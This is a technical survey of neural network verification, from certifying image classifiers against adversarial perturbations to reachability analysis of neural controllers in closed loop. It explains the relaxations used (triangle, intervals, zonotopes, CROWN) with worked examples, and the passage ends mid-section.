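# Relaxations of neural networks: from certifying robustness to adversarial perturbations to verifying neural controllers in closed loop

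## What is certified: a network alone and a network in control

Neural network verification means trying to prove that a network behaves as required on every input in a set. These sets are usually infinite, so testing alone cannot provide the proof. Most practical methods use relaxations, which replace the parts of the network that are hard to analyze with simpler bounds that contain all of its possible outputs. A single calculation with these bounds covers the whole set. Researchers first developed these methods for image classifiers, where a tiny change to a picture can change the classification. They now also apply them to networks that steer aircraft, drones and other physical systems.

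### Layers and adversarial examples

A feedforward network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Write h₀ for the input x. Layer k takes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and adds constants,

zₖ = Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ,

where training has fixed the matrix Wₖ and the vector bₖ. It then applies a nonlinear function σ to each entry separately, hₖ = σ(zₖ). Each entry with its σ is a neuron. The last layer usually leaves σ out, so the network's output y is simply the last z. A common choice of σ is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero: max(0, z). Two others, tanh and the sigmoid, are smooth S-shaped curves. Tanh levels off at −1 and 1, the sigmoid at 0 and 1. In a classifier y holds one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the answer. In a controller y is an action, such as a torque or an acceleration.

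An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered by a small amount so that the network gives a wrong output. The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image x and a wrong label, and searched for the change r with the smallest Euclidean length that made the network assign that label to x + r. Finding the exact minimum was too hard, so they approximated it with a standard optimiser. For every sample they tried, on every network they studied, the search produced a misclassified image that was hard to tell from the original.

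Their comparison with random noise shows why testing is a poor defence. On images of handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits barely readable, but the classifier still got about half of them right. Deliberate changes of around 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero. Someone who had tested only with random noise would have concluded that the classifier was very robust.

### Certification as a minimisation

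A certificate against adversarial examples must cover a specified set of inputs, called the perturbation set. This is usually a norm ball, the set of all x with ‖x − x₀‖ₚ ≤ ε, where x₀ is the original input. With p = ∞, each pixel may change by at most ε, independently of the others, so the ball is a box. With p = 2, the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change, and with p = 1, to the sum of the absolute changes. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in their survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, explain that p = ∞ and p = 1 are common because they lead to linear constraints. The choice has little to do with how people judge pictures. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees can change many pixel values by far more than ε, in which case a certificate for the ball does not cover the rotated image.

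Certification then becomes an optimisation problem, which Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, uses as the common form for several kinds of analysis:

minimise c(y) over all x in the perturbation set, subject to zₖ = Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ and hₖ = σ(zₖ) in every layer.

Here c is a number computed from the output, chosen so that the requirement holds exactly when c is positive. For a classifier, c is the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class. If the minimum of c over the ball is positive, the correct class scores higher than that rival everywhere in the ball. A classifier with ten classes has nine rivals, so it requires nine minimisations. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) defines a classifier as robust if the smallest of these minima is positive. Showing that it is positive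 gives a certificate, which is a proof that the classifier's answer is the same at every point of the perturbation set.

The same form applies to a controller. If c selects one coordinate of the action, the minimum is the lowest value the network can give that coordinate over the set, and minimizing the negative of the coordinate gives the highest value with its sign flipped.

The equations hₖ = σ(zₖ), unlike the weighted sums, make the problem non-convex, so an algorithm that keeps moving downhill can stop at a minimum that is not the lowest one. For ReLU networks the exact problem is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves it in time polynomial in the network's size in the worst case. Moving downhill is still useful to an attacker, because any input with c below zero is a counterexample, however it was found. But a search that fails to find a counterexample doesn't prove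 that none exists.

### Why a lower bound is enough

A proof needs only a lower bound on the minimum. A relaxation provides one by replacing each equation h = σ(z) with two inequalities that bound h by a lower and an upper function of z that have σ between them. Every computation of the real network satisfies these inequalities, but so do some combinations of values that no input produces. The minimum over this larger set therefore cannot be higher than the true minimum, so if it is positive, the true minimum is positive too and the property is proved. *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (2022) uses the term relaxation gap for the difference between the two minimums.

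A negative lower bound decides nothing, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Beta-CROWN*: the true minimum may lie on either side of zero. A toy network shows how this happens. Let the single input x range from −1 to 1, and let

c = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) + 0.5.

As x goes from −1 to 0, c rises from 0.5 to 1.5, and it stays there for all larger x. The true minimum is therefore 0.5, and the property holds. Bounding each neuron separately puts ReLU(x + 1) between 0 and 2 and ReLU(x) between 0 and 1, so c is at least 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it combines the first neuron's value at x = −1 with the second's at x = 1, and no single input produces both values.

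Splitting the input range at zero tightens the bound. On the left half ReLU(x) is always 0, and on the right half ReLU(x + 1) is at least 1, so the same crude arithmetic now gives a lower bound of 0.5 on both sides. Many verifiers likewise split the problem and bound each piece again when their first bound is negative.

Any such pair of inequalities is valid only over a known range of z. A verifier therefore needs pre-activation bounds, which are a lower limit l and an upper limit u on the value that enters each neuron's σ. In the toy network they are 0 and 2 for one neuron and −1 and 1 for the other. A ReLU returns its input unchanged if l ≥ 0 and always returns zero if u ≤ 0. It is exactly linear in both cases, so the relaxation loses no accuracy. A neuron with l < 0 < u is called unstable. Its ReLU has a kink inside the range, so the relaxation has to cover both branches, at best with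 a triangle around them. Tanh and the sigmoid have no straight pieces, so a relaxation with straight lines loses some accuracy at every neuron whose input can vary.

Finding l and u is the verification problem again on a smaller scale. As Salman and colleagues describe, the verifier cuts the network off at the neuron, takes its z as the quantity c, and minimises and maximises it. It does this layer by layer, since the relaxations in one layer depend on the ranges computed in earlier layers. A practical network can have millions of neurons, each with its own subproblems, so much of the research has gone into bounds that are quick to compute rather than exact. Wide ranges in early layers also make more neurons unstable and their relaxations looser, which makes the ranges in later layers wider still.

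### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier can report that a property holds, that it is violated, or that the result is unknown. It is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. Even a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. A single pass with a relaxation is sound but incomplete, because of the negative bounds just described. Adding the splitting step can make the method complete, although even a complete verifier often returns "unknown" under a time limit.

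α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the field's annual competition in 2026, combines all of this. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe the usual order of work: it searches for a counterexample by moving downhill, then tries one pass of bounds, and starts splitting only if neither has settled the question.

The competition's scoring reflects how much the field values soundness. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that a correct proof or a correct counterexample earned 10 points, an "unknown" earned none, and a wrong answer lost 150. When two tools disagreed, the burden of proof lay with the one reporting a violation, since the organisers can check a counterexample by running the network. One entrant, SobolBox, estimates the range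 of a network's outputs by sampling the network and optimising from the most extreme samples. That range is an under-approximation and can miss the worst case, so the tool's developer describes its "holds" results as high-confidence but unsound.

### Closing the loop

A controller never acts just once. The physical system that it steers is the plant, and the plant's equations of motion turn the current state x(t) and the control action into the next state:

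x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t))).

Here π is the neural network, f is the plant, and the state might consist of positions, angles and speeds. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) calls such a system a neural feedback loop, since each action affects the network's next input. Small changes in the input matter even without an attacker, because the starting state is known only roughly and the sensors are noisy. The resulting set of possible inputs serves as the perturbation set.

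The properties of a closed loop depend on more than the network in it. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a closed-loop competition that includes VerticalCAS, a set of nine small ReLU networks that advise a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The vertical separation must stay above 100 feet over ten one-second steps. At the start, the other aircraft is about 130 feet below and the pilot's own is already descending. CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, proved that the requirement holds for an initial descent of 22.5 feet per second if the pilot always responds with the middle permitted acceleration. It found a violation when the pilot instead picks the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest together. The networks were the same in both cases, so analysing them alone could not have distinguished the two.

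What one wants to know is where the system can be at each moment. The reachable set R(t) contains all states possible at time t from a given set of starting states. R(0) is the starting set, and R(t+1) is what the loop makes of R(t) in one step. A reach-avoid property then has two parts:

- R(N), the reachable set at the final time N, lies entirely inside a goal set.
- At no time from 0 to N does R(t) touch the unsafe set.

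In one of the competition's benchmarks, a simulated robot starts in a small square around the point (3, 3). After six seconds, it must be within half a unit of the origin in each direction, without having entered a square obstacle on the way.

Computing R(t) exactly is intractable in all but trivial cases, so verifiers compute a larger set that contains it. Li and colleagues treat the plant and controller as one function, bound it over the current box of states to get a box that contains every possible successor, and repeat. If these over-approximated sets end inside the goal and stay clear of the unsafe set, the true sets do too, because the over-approximated sets contain them. If an over-approximated set overlaps the unsafe set, the result is inconclusive, as it can be with the lower bound, because the overlap may consist of states that the system never visits.

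One difference between verifying a controller in closed loop and certifying an image classifier is that the controller has few inputs but the analysis must cover many passes through its network. In the 2026 competition for networks in isolation, according to Ladner and colleagues, the largest image classifier had about 150,000 inputs and a smaller one had 3,072, while the networks that serve as certificates for control systems had between two and six. In the closed-loop competition, the quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, has twelve state variables, but its controller acts 50 times in five seconds. Having few inputs makes it practical to split their ranges. Halving the range of each of twelve inputs gives 4,096 pieces, which a graphics processor can handle in one batch. Doing the same with 3,072 inputs would give a number of pieces 925 digits long.

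The other difference makes verification harder. A classifier's output bounds are used once, to check their sign. In a feedback loop, the bounds computed at one step become the input set for the next, and the calculation treats every spurious state as one the system might really be in. The larger set widens the pre-activation bounds, which loosens the relaxations, so conservatism compounds over time, as Everett notes. If every step made the set 10% wider than it should be, after 50 steps it would be more than 100 times too wide. The computed set can grow even while a good controller draws the true trajectories together. Sasaki and colleagues report such a case with a spacecraft that has to stay below a speed limit for 40 seconds while it approaches another. CORA's simulated runs looked stable, but its reachable set exploded, and the result was "unknown".

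## 2013 to 2017: failed defences and exact verifiers

Before turning to proofs, researchers tried to train networks to resist adversarial examples or to filter them out, and judged success by running the attacks they knew. Two further findings by Szegedy and colleagues had made the problem look serious and treatable. Images altered to fool one network often fooled another, even one trained on entirely different images, so an attacker did not need access to the target. Mixing adversarial examples into the training data also reduced a small digit classifier's ordinary test error from 1.6% to below 1.2%. But generating each example required a slow optimisation, so this training was impractical for larger networks.

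### Training against attacks

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced the cost to a single step. They started from a weighted sum of n inputs. If an attacker moves every input by ε in the direction that raises the sum, the sum grows by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. The limit ε on each pixel stays the same however large the image is, but the total effect grows with n, so many invisible changes can add up to a large one. Since ReLU networks behave almost linearly over short distances, the same trick should work on them. The attacker computes the gradient of the training loss L with respect to the input and shifts each pixel by ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss:

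x + ε · sign(∇ₓL).

This is the fast gradient sign method. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.25, it made a digit classifier misclassify 89.4% of the altered images. Goodfellow and colleagues then trained a network on equal parts clean and altered images, making new alterations as the weights changed. This method, called adversarial training, cut the error on altered images to 17.9%. Training on images with random noise of the same size left the error between 86% and 91%.

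The 17.9% applied only to that one-step attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote down what the training ought to achieve against any attack in the perturbation set:

choose the weights θ to minimise the average, over the data, of max L(θ, x + δ, label) over all ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The attacker solves the inner maximisation, and the trainer solves the outer minimisation. Projected gradient descent approximates the inner maximum by repeatedly taking a small gradient-sign step and moving the result back into the ball if it has left it. Under the strongest attacks tried, networks trained this way kept an accuracy of over 89% on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object.

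To check whether their attack missed anything, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The final losses clustered closely, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, but accepted that isolated points with a far higher loss could exist. A proof of robustness needs an upper bound on the inner maximum, and an attack gives only a lower bound. The true robust share is therefore at most 46%.

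### Defences that broke

Other researchers tried to detect and reject adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, attacked ten detection methods from seven papers and defeated them all. One method adds an "adversarial" class and trains the network to assign altered images to it. It caught 98.5% of the examples that Carlini and Wagner had made against the original network. When they ran the same attack on the defended network, it succeeded every time, and the average change it needed was 10% larger. Of the ten methods, five added no robustness against an attacker who knew about them, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

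The next round of defences fared much the same. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading conference. All nine were claimed, but not proved, to be robust against an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Seven relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients, meaning that adversarial examples still existed but the gradient no longer led to them.

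A typical defence of this kind cleans the image with an operation g that has no useful derivative, then passes it to the classifier. Since g changes the image very little, an attacker can run the whole pipeline but treat g as the identity when computing the gradient. This gradient is slightly wrong at each step but good enough over many steps. Against defences that randomise the input, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. Athalye and colleagues used such methods to break six of the seven defences completely and one partially.

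The two remaining defences both used adversarial training. The method of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, and a variant kept 15% at about half that ε. These results are evidence for adversarial training, but they come from failed attacks, and several of the broken defences had also survived every attack their designers tried. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defender has to show that no attack works, since an attacker needs only one that does. Their study excluded two defences with provable claims.

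### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

A verifier can show that no attack works, but in early 2017 verifiers could handle only tiny networks. According to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), dedicated tools had only managed networks such as one with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. The paper's test case was ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system picks its advice from a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is large for certified avionics hardware. Engineers had developed a set of 45 neural networks that could replace the table in under 3 megabytes.

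Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Its six hidden layers contain 300 ReLUs in total. The five outputs score the possible advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. Earlier certification work had included tests on 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these did not prove the networks safe.

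If a verifier decides for every ReLU whether it is active (h = z) or inactive (h = 0), the network becomes linear and verification becomes a linear program, which the simplex algorithm solves efficiently. But 300 ReLUs allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive states. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) attributes the limited use of SMT solvers, general-purpose programs that combine logical case analysis with arithmetic, to this exponential growth.

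Reluplex, short for "ReLU with simplex", puts the decisions off for as long as it can:

1. It writes down the network's weighted sums together with the negation of the property, so that any solution is a counterexample.
2. It gives each ReLU separate variables for z and h, which may temporarily disagree.
3. It uses simplex steps to satisfy the linear constraints, then picks a ReLU with h ≠ max(0, z), corrects one of the two values, and repairs whatever linear constraints that upsets.
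4. If it has had to correct the same ReLU five times, it splits the problem into an active and an inactive case.

As it searches, Reluplex keeps tightening the limits l and u, which settles many ReLUs without a split. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs settled the rest. Reluplex solved each of eight simple test problems within 93 seconds. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser and the best of the five general tools they compared with Reluplex, solved three within the four-hour limit.

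The real safety properties were much harder. These are five of the ten:

| Property | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold if the other aircraft is distant and much slower | 45 | Proved for 41, timeout for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 together |
| No "clear of conflict" in a set of encounters with the other aircraft directly ahead | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours together |
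| "Strong right" if the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| No strong turn if the vertical separation is large | 1 | Timeout | – |
| After "weak left" and with large vertical separation, only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

The counterexample was a real discrepancy between the network and the lookup table. Simulations had already shown signs of it, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

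Katz and colleagues also checked robustness to small perturbations around five arbitrary inputs. For one of these inputs, on the same network, the proof time grew with the perturbation radius, from 6 seconds at 0.01 to about 22 minutes at 0.05 and about four hours at 0.1.

These proofs have two limits. First, Reluplex used ordinary floating-point arithmetic, and its developers say that their safeguards against rounding errors do not guarantee soundness. Second, the properties concern single advisories. Katz and colleagues left for later work the closed-loop question of whether an aircraft that follows the advice step after step avoids a collision. The ACAS Xu networks still became a standard test, and Ladner and colleagues list them among the benchmarks for 2026.

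### Why exact verification is hard

The same paper proves that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether some input satisfies given linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. It is in NP because a proposed input can be checked easily by running the network. To show that it is as hard as anything in NP, Katz and colleagues turn 3-SAT, a problem already known to be that hard, into a question about a network.

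A 3-SAT problem consists of n clauses of the form "q₁ or q₂ or q₃", where each q is a true-or-false variable or the negation of one. It asks whether some choice of values makes every clause true. The network gets one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Negation is just 1 − x. For each clause, a single ReLU computes

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which is 0 if all three are false and exactly 1 if one, two or three are true. The network adds up the n clause values, and the property asks whether the sum can equal n. It can if and only if the 3-SAT problem has a solution, so a fast method for all such networks would also be a fast method for 3-SAT.

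One gap remains, because a network's inputs are real numbers and x = 0.5 is neither true nor false. The construction printed in the paper for excluding such values does not work, as it lets 0.5 through. But the proof is easy to repair. For every input x between 0 and 1, require

x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0.

When x ≤ 0.5, the left side equals x, so x must be 0. When x > 0.5, it equals 1 − x, so x must be 1.

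### One binary variable per unstable neuron

Reluplex needed its own search algorithm. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, instead translated the problem for existing solvers that handle linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Stable neurons are already linear. For an unstable neuron, with l < 0 < u, they add a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

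h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l(1 − a).

When a = 0, the first and third constraints give h = 0, and the second then gives z ≤ 0. When a = 1, the second and fourth give h = z, and the first then gives z ≥ 0. These are the two branches of the ReLU, so the encoding is exact.

Verification time depends much more on the number of unstable neurons than on the size of the network. Tjeng and colleagues compared two digit classifiers of identical design, each with 4,804 ReLUs, at ε = 0.1. The first, trained for provable robustness, averaged 121 unstable ReLUs and 3.5 seconds per image. The second, trained adversarially, averaged 546 and 136 seconds. Good values of l and u matter just as much. When Tjeng and colleagues replaced these two limits in the encoding with a single symmetric one, the average time on the first network rose from 3.5 seconds to more than an hour.

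An exact verifier can also measure how much an attack misses. For one digit classifier at ε = 0.1, projected gradient descent found errors on 4.11% of the test images, and the true figure was 4.38%. At ε = 0.4, with a network of the same design trained for that radius, the attack found errors on 39%, and the true figure was 49%. No one could have determined the size of either gap from the attack alone.

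On digit images, this verifier was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex. Its approach, mixed-integer programming, is still in use. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, the 2026 competition winner, applies it to smaller networks.

### The triangle

Suppose that a may be any number from 0 to 1. The solver then has no cases to search, only an ordinary linear program. The inequality h ≤ u·a says that a is at least h/u. Since l is negative, putting this into the last inequality gives h ≤ z − l + l·h/u, which rearranges to

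h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Ehlers (2017) had published this bound a few months earlier in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*. Between l and u, the graph of the ReLU is flat up to the origin and then rises, so it never goes above the straight line joining its endpoints, (l, 0) and (u, u). This line, with slope u/(u − l), is the upper bound, and the lower bounds are h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z. Together the three inequalities enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). No smaller convex region contains the graph, so this is the tightest convex relaxation for one neuron considered by itself.

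The triangle has a base of length −l and a height of u, so its area is −lu/2. Its error is largest at z = 0, where the true output is 0 but the relaxation allows values up to −lu/(u − l). For l = −1 and u = 1, the area and the largest error are both 0.5. Doubling the interval to [−2, 2] quadruples the area to 2 and doubles the largest error to 1. The error also depends on where the kink falls in the interval. The interval from −0.1 to 1.9 is as wide as the one from −1 to 1, but its largest error is only 0.095 because the neuron is active on almost all of it. A larger perturbation set widens the interval at every neuron, which enlarges each triangle and loosens the final bound.

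Ehlers used the triangle to speed up an exact search. His tool, Planet, fixes ReLUs as active or inactive one after another and keeps triangles for those it has not yet fixed. If the resulting linear program has no solution, no way of fixing the remaining ReLUs can have one either, so Planet discards all of those cases. Before the search, it runs two linear programs per neuron to raise l and reduce u, builds smaller triangles from the new limits, and repeats. On most of Ehlers's collision-prediction problems, Gurobi was far too slow on its own but slightly faster than Planet when given the same triangles.

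Image classifiers were harder to verify. Ehlers trained a deliberately small digit classifier with 18 ReLUs and 48 max-pooling nodes, which output the largest of their inputs. Planet proved in under two minutes that changing each pixel not near the border by up to 8% could not make the network classify a particular 3 as a 4. With changes of up to 12%, it had not finished after four hours.

At the end of 2017, exact verifiers could handle networks with a few hundred ReLUs, if one could wait hours or days. Image classifiers were far larger. In a later version of their paper, Tjeng and colleagues verified a digit classifier with 48,064 ReLUs, but its training had left only about 312 of them unstable per image. As late as 2021, Everett wrote that exact solving was often too slow for ordinary networks of reasonable size. Even the relaxed problem required a lot of computation for a network with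 48,064 ReLUs, since solving two linear programs per neuron would mean about 96,000 for a single image. A practical method would have to find l and u for every neuron without calling a solver.

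## 2018: intervals and linear bounds passed through the network

Between late 2017 and early 2019, several research groups found ways to compute l and u without a solver, using little more than the network's own matrix multiplications. Their methods differ mainly in what they pass from layer to layer. The simplest passes two numbers per neuron, while the others pass linear expressions, which preserve some information about how neurons vary together.

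The toy network from earlier, without its constant 0.5, is enough to compare them:

f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x).

For x between −1 and 1, its true range is [0, 1].

### Intervals

Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives each neuron a lower and an upper number and computes the next layer's numbers from them. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, write each interval as a centre μ and a radius r, which is half its width. A layer of weighted sums turns these into

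μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r,

where |W| is the matrix W with all its minus signs removed. The radius needs absolute values because, in the worst case, every input moves in whichever direction raises the sum. ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid never decrease, so IBP simply applies them to both ends of the interval.

In the toy network, the input has centre 0 and radius 1:

- The two sums, x + 1 and x, have centres 1 and 0 and radius 1, so their intervals are [0, 2] and [−1, 1].
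- ReLU turns these into [0, 2] and [0, 1], with centres 1 and 0.5 and radii 1 and 0.5.
- The output weights are 1 and −1. The output's centre is therefore 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, its radius is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and its interval is [−1, 2].

This interval is three times as wide as the true range, again because the arithmetic ignores that both neurons depend on the same x.

Gowal and colleagues avoid part of this loss with a simple change to how IBP compares two classes. They subtract one class's row of the last weight matrix from the other's and bound the difference in scores directly, so a hidden neuron that raises both scores equally cancels out. If IBP instead bounded each score separately and subtracted the rival class's highest value from the correct class's lowest, it would count that neuron's uncertainty twice.

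The whole calculation takes about as much compute as running the network twice. On ordinary networks the result is often too loose to prove anything, but it can be tight on networks trained to keep these intervals small. For one such digit classifier at ε = 0.3, Gowal and colleagues could not certify 8.21% of the test images with IBP alone. An exact solver, with a time limit and a linear program as a fallback, reduced this only to 8.05%. They also applied IBP to a network with 1.8 million hidden neurons, which was too large for the exact solver.

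### Zonotopes

A zonotope is a set of points whose coordinates are all linear expressions in the same few unknowns. Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018), in *AI2*, used zonotopes to certify neural networks. They borrowed the idea from abstract interpretation, a framework for analysing a computer program by running it on whole sets of values at once. Each neuron's value has the form

α₀ + α₁ε₁ + α₂ε₂ + …,

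where every noise symbol εᵢ can be any number from −1 to 1. If two neurons share a noise symbol, they vary together. A layer of weighted sums only adds and scales such expressions, so it introduces no error.

A ReLU needs an approximation if the neuron is unstable. According to Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, AI2 used a general-purpose operation for merging zonotopes, which was slow and imprecise. Their own system, DeepZ, encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines and picks the slope that gives the strip the smallest area. That slope is λ = u/(u − l), the slope of the triangle's upper edge. The output becomes

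h = λz + μ + μ·ε_new, with μ = −lu/(2(u − l)).

The new noise symbol covers the distance between the two lines.

In the toy network, x = ε₁. The first neuron's sum, 1 + ε₁, is never negative, so ReLU leaves it unchanged. For the second neuron l = −1 and u = 1, so λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.25, and its output is 0.5ε₁ + 0.25 + 0.25ε₂. Subtracting gives

f = 0.75 + 0.5ε₁ − 0.25ε₂,

which ranges from 0 to 1.5. Half of the ε₁ term has cancelled. Intervals cannot produce such a cancellation.

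A larger perturbation set tends to make more neurons unstable, and each unstable neuron adds a noise symbol, which makes the expressions longer and the analysis slower. On a digit classifier with 610 hidden neurons, DeepZ was far more precise than AI2 and also faster. The largest network tested was a convolutional network with 88,500 hidden neurons, which Singh and colleagues trained with a method designed to make certification easier. At ε = 0.1, DeepZ verified 97% of cases on this network, taking an average of 133 seconds each. On a similarly trained network with 34,688 hidden neurons, it verified 97% of cases at ε = 0.1 and 37% at ε = 0.3.

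### Substituting from the output back to the input

Zonotopes move forward through the network. Linear bound propagation usually moves backward, and its best-known version is CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced. Suppose that l and u are already known for every neuron, and that the aim is a lower bound on c, a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs plus a constant. CROWN then works as follows:

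1. **Choose two lines for each unstable neuron.** The upper line is the top edge of the triangle, u(z − l)/(u − l). The lower line is αz, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. Such a line passes through the origin and stays below both branches of the ReLU. Stable neurons keep their exact linear form.
2. **Replace each h by one of its lines.** If h has a positive coefficient in c, a smaller h makes c smaller, so the lower line gives a valid lower bound. If the coefficient is negative, a larger h makes c smaller, so CROWN uses the upper line.
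3. **Substitute the weighted sums.** The bound is now a linear function of the values z in that layer. Replacing z by Wh + b turns it into a linear function of the previous layer's outputs, with no further loss.
4. **Repeat until only the input is left.** The result is a single inequality, c ≥ a·x + d, that holds for every x in the perturbation set.
5. **Minimise the right-hand side over the norm ball.** This has a closed-form solution:

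min (a·x + d) = a·x₀ + d − ε‖a‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The norm ‖·‖_q is the dual norm of ‖·‖ₚ. For p = ∞, the worst change moves each input by ε against the sign of its coefficient, which lowers the weighted sum by ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients, so q = 1. For p = 2, the worst change points opposite to a and lowers the weighted sum by ε times the Euclidean length of a, so q = 2. For p = 1, the worst change puts the whole budget into the input with the largest absolute coefficient and lowers the weighted sum by ε times that absolute coefficient, so q = ∞. The same backward pass therefore works for all three balls, and only the last step of the calculation changes.

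An upper bound on c follows in the same way with the two lines swapped and the last term added instead of subtracted.

### The toy network with linear bounds

The first neuron's sum lies in [0, 2], so its output is exactly x + 1. The second neuron's sum is x, with l = −1 and u = 1. Its upper line is (x + 1)/2 and its lower line is αx.

For the lower bound on f, the second neuron has the coefficient −1, so CROWN subtracts its upper line:

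f ≥ (x + 1) − (x + 1)/2 = 0.5x + 0.5.

The ball has its centre at x₀ = 0 and a radius of 1, so the minimum is 0.5 − 1 · 0.5 = 0, which is the true minimum.

For the upper bound, CROWN subtracts the lower line:

f ≤ (x + 1) − αx = 1 + (1 − α)x.

The maximum is 1 + (1 − α) = 2 − α, where α is the slope of the lower line. A slope of 0 gives the range [0, 2], and a slope of 1 gives [0, 1], which is exact. With a slope of 0.5, the two lines are parallel and the range is [0, 1.5], the same as with zonotopes. Since the lower bound is 0 in all three cases, a single backward pass proves that f + 0.5 is positive, without splitting the input range as the proof with intervals required.

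The best slope depends on what the rest of the network does with the neuron, so a slope of 1 is not always the better choice. If the output were −ReLU(x), whose true maximum is 0, the same steps would give an upper bound of α. A slope of 0 would then give the exact maximum, while a slope of 1 would give a bound of 1.

Zhang and colleagues choose each neuron's α from that neuron's bounds alone, setting α = 1 if u is at least as large as −l and α = 0 otherwise. This minimises the area between the ReLU and its lower line. On the interval from −1 to 1, both slopes give the same area, and the rule happens to choose α = 1, which is exact for the toy network. Later methods optimise the slopes for the final bound instead. Zhang and colleagues also allow quadratic curves, which can follow the ReLU more closely than lines but require an iterative optimiser in the last step.

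### Bounds for the hidden layers

The procedure requires the bounds l and u to be known. In the first layer they are easy to compute exactly, because each sum is a linear function of the input and its minimum and maximum have a closed form. From the second layer on, CROWN needs a separate backward pass for each neuron to find l and u, working through the layers in order.

*An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) shows the benefit of back-substitution on a network with two inputs between −1 and 1. The first hidden layer computes h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and a neuron in the second layer adds them. Since h₁ and h₂ are each at most 2, interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 4 for their sum. The linear upper bounds on h₁ and h₂ are 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 1 and 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1. Adding these cancels x₂ and leaves x₁ + 2, which is at most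 3. The true maximum is 2, so back-substitution removes half of the interval bound's error.

The passes for one layer can run together as products of matrices. In a network with m layers of n neurons each, one such product takes about n³ multiplications, and the passes for layer k need about k products, so CROWN's total over all layers grows as m²n³. IBP multiplies a matrix by a vector twice per layer, so its total grows only as mn². For ten layers of 1,000 neurons, CROWN needs very roughly 100 billion multiplications and IBP 20 million.

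Since l and u depend on ε, so do the lines in every layer, and no simple formula gives the largest ε that CROWN can certify. Zhang and colleagues find it by binary search, repeating the whole calculation for each value they try.

### Three routes to similar bounds

Two earlier methods are special cases of this procedure. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, started from the linear program that the triangles produce. Every linear minimisation problem has a dual, a maximisation problem in which any permitted choice of variables gives a lower bound on the original minimum. A verifier can therefore get a valid bound without solving the dual.

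Wong and Kolter showed that the dual of the triangle program is a backward pass through the network, like the one that computes gradients during training. The dual has one free number between 0 and 1 for each unstable neuron, which corresponds to the slope α of the lower line in CROWN. They fixed it at u/(u − l), which makes the lower line parallel to the upper one.

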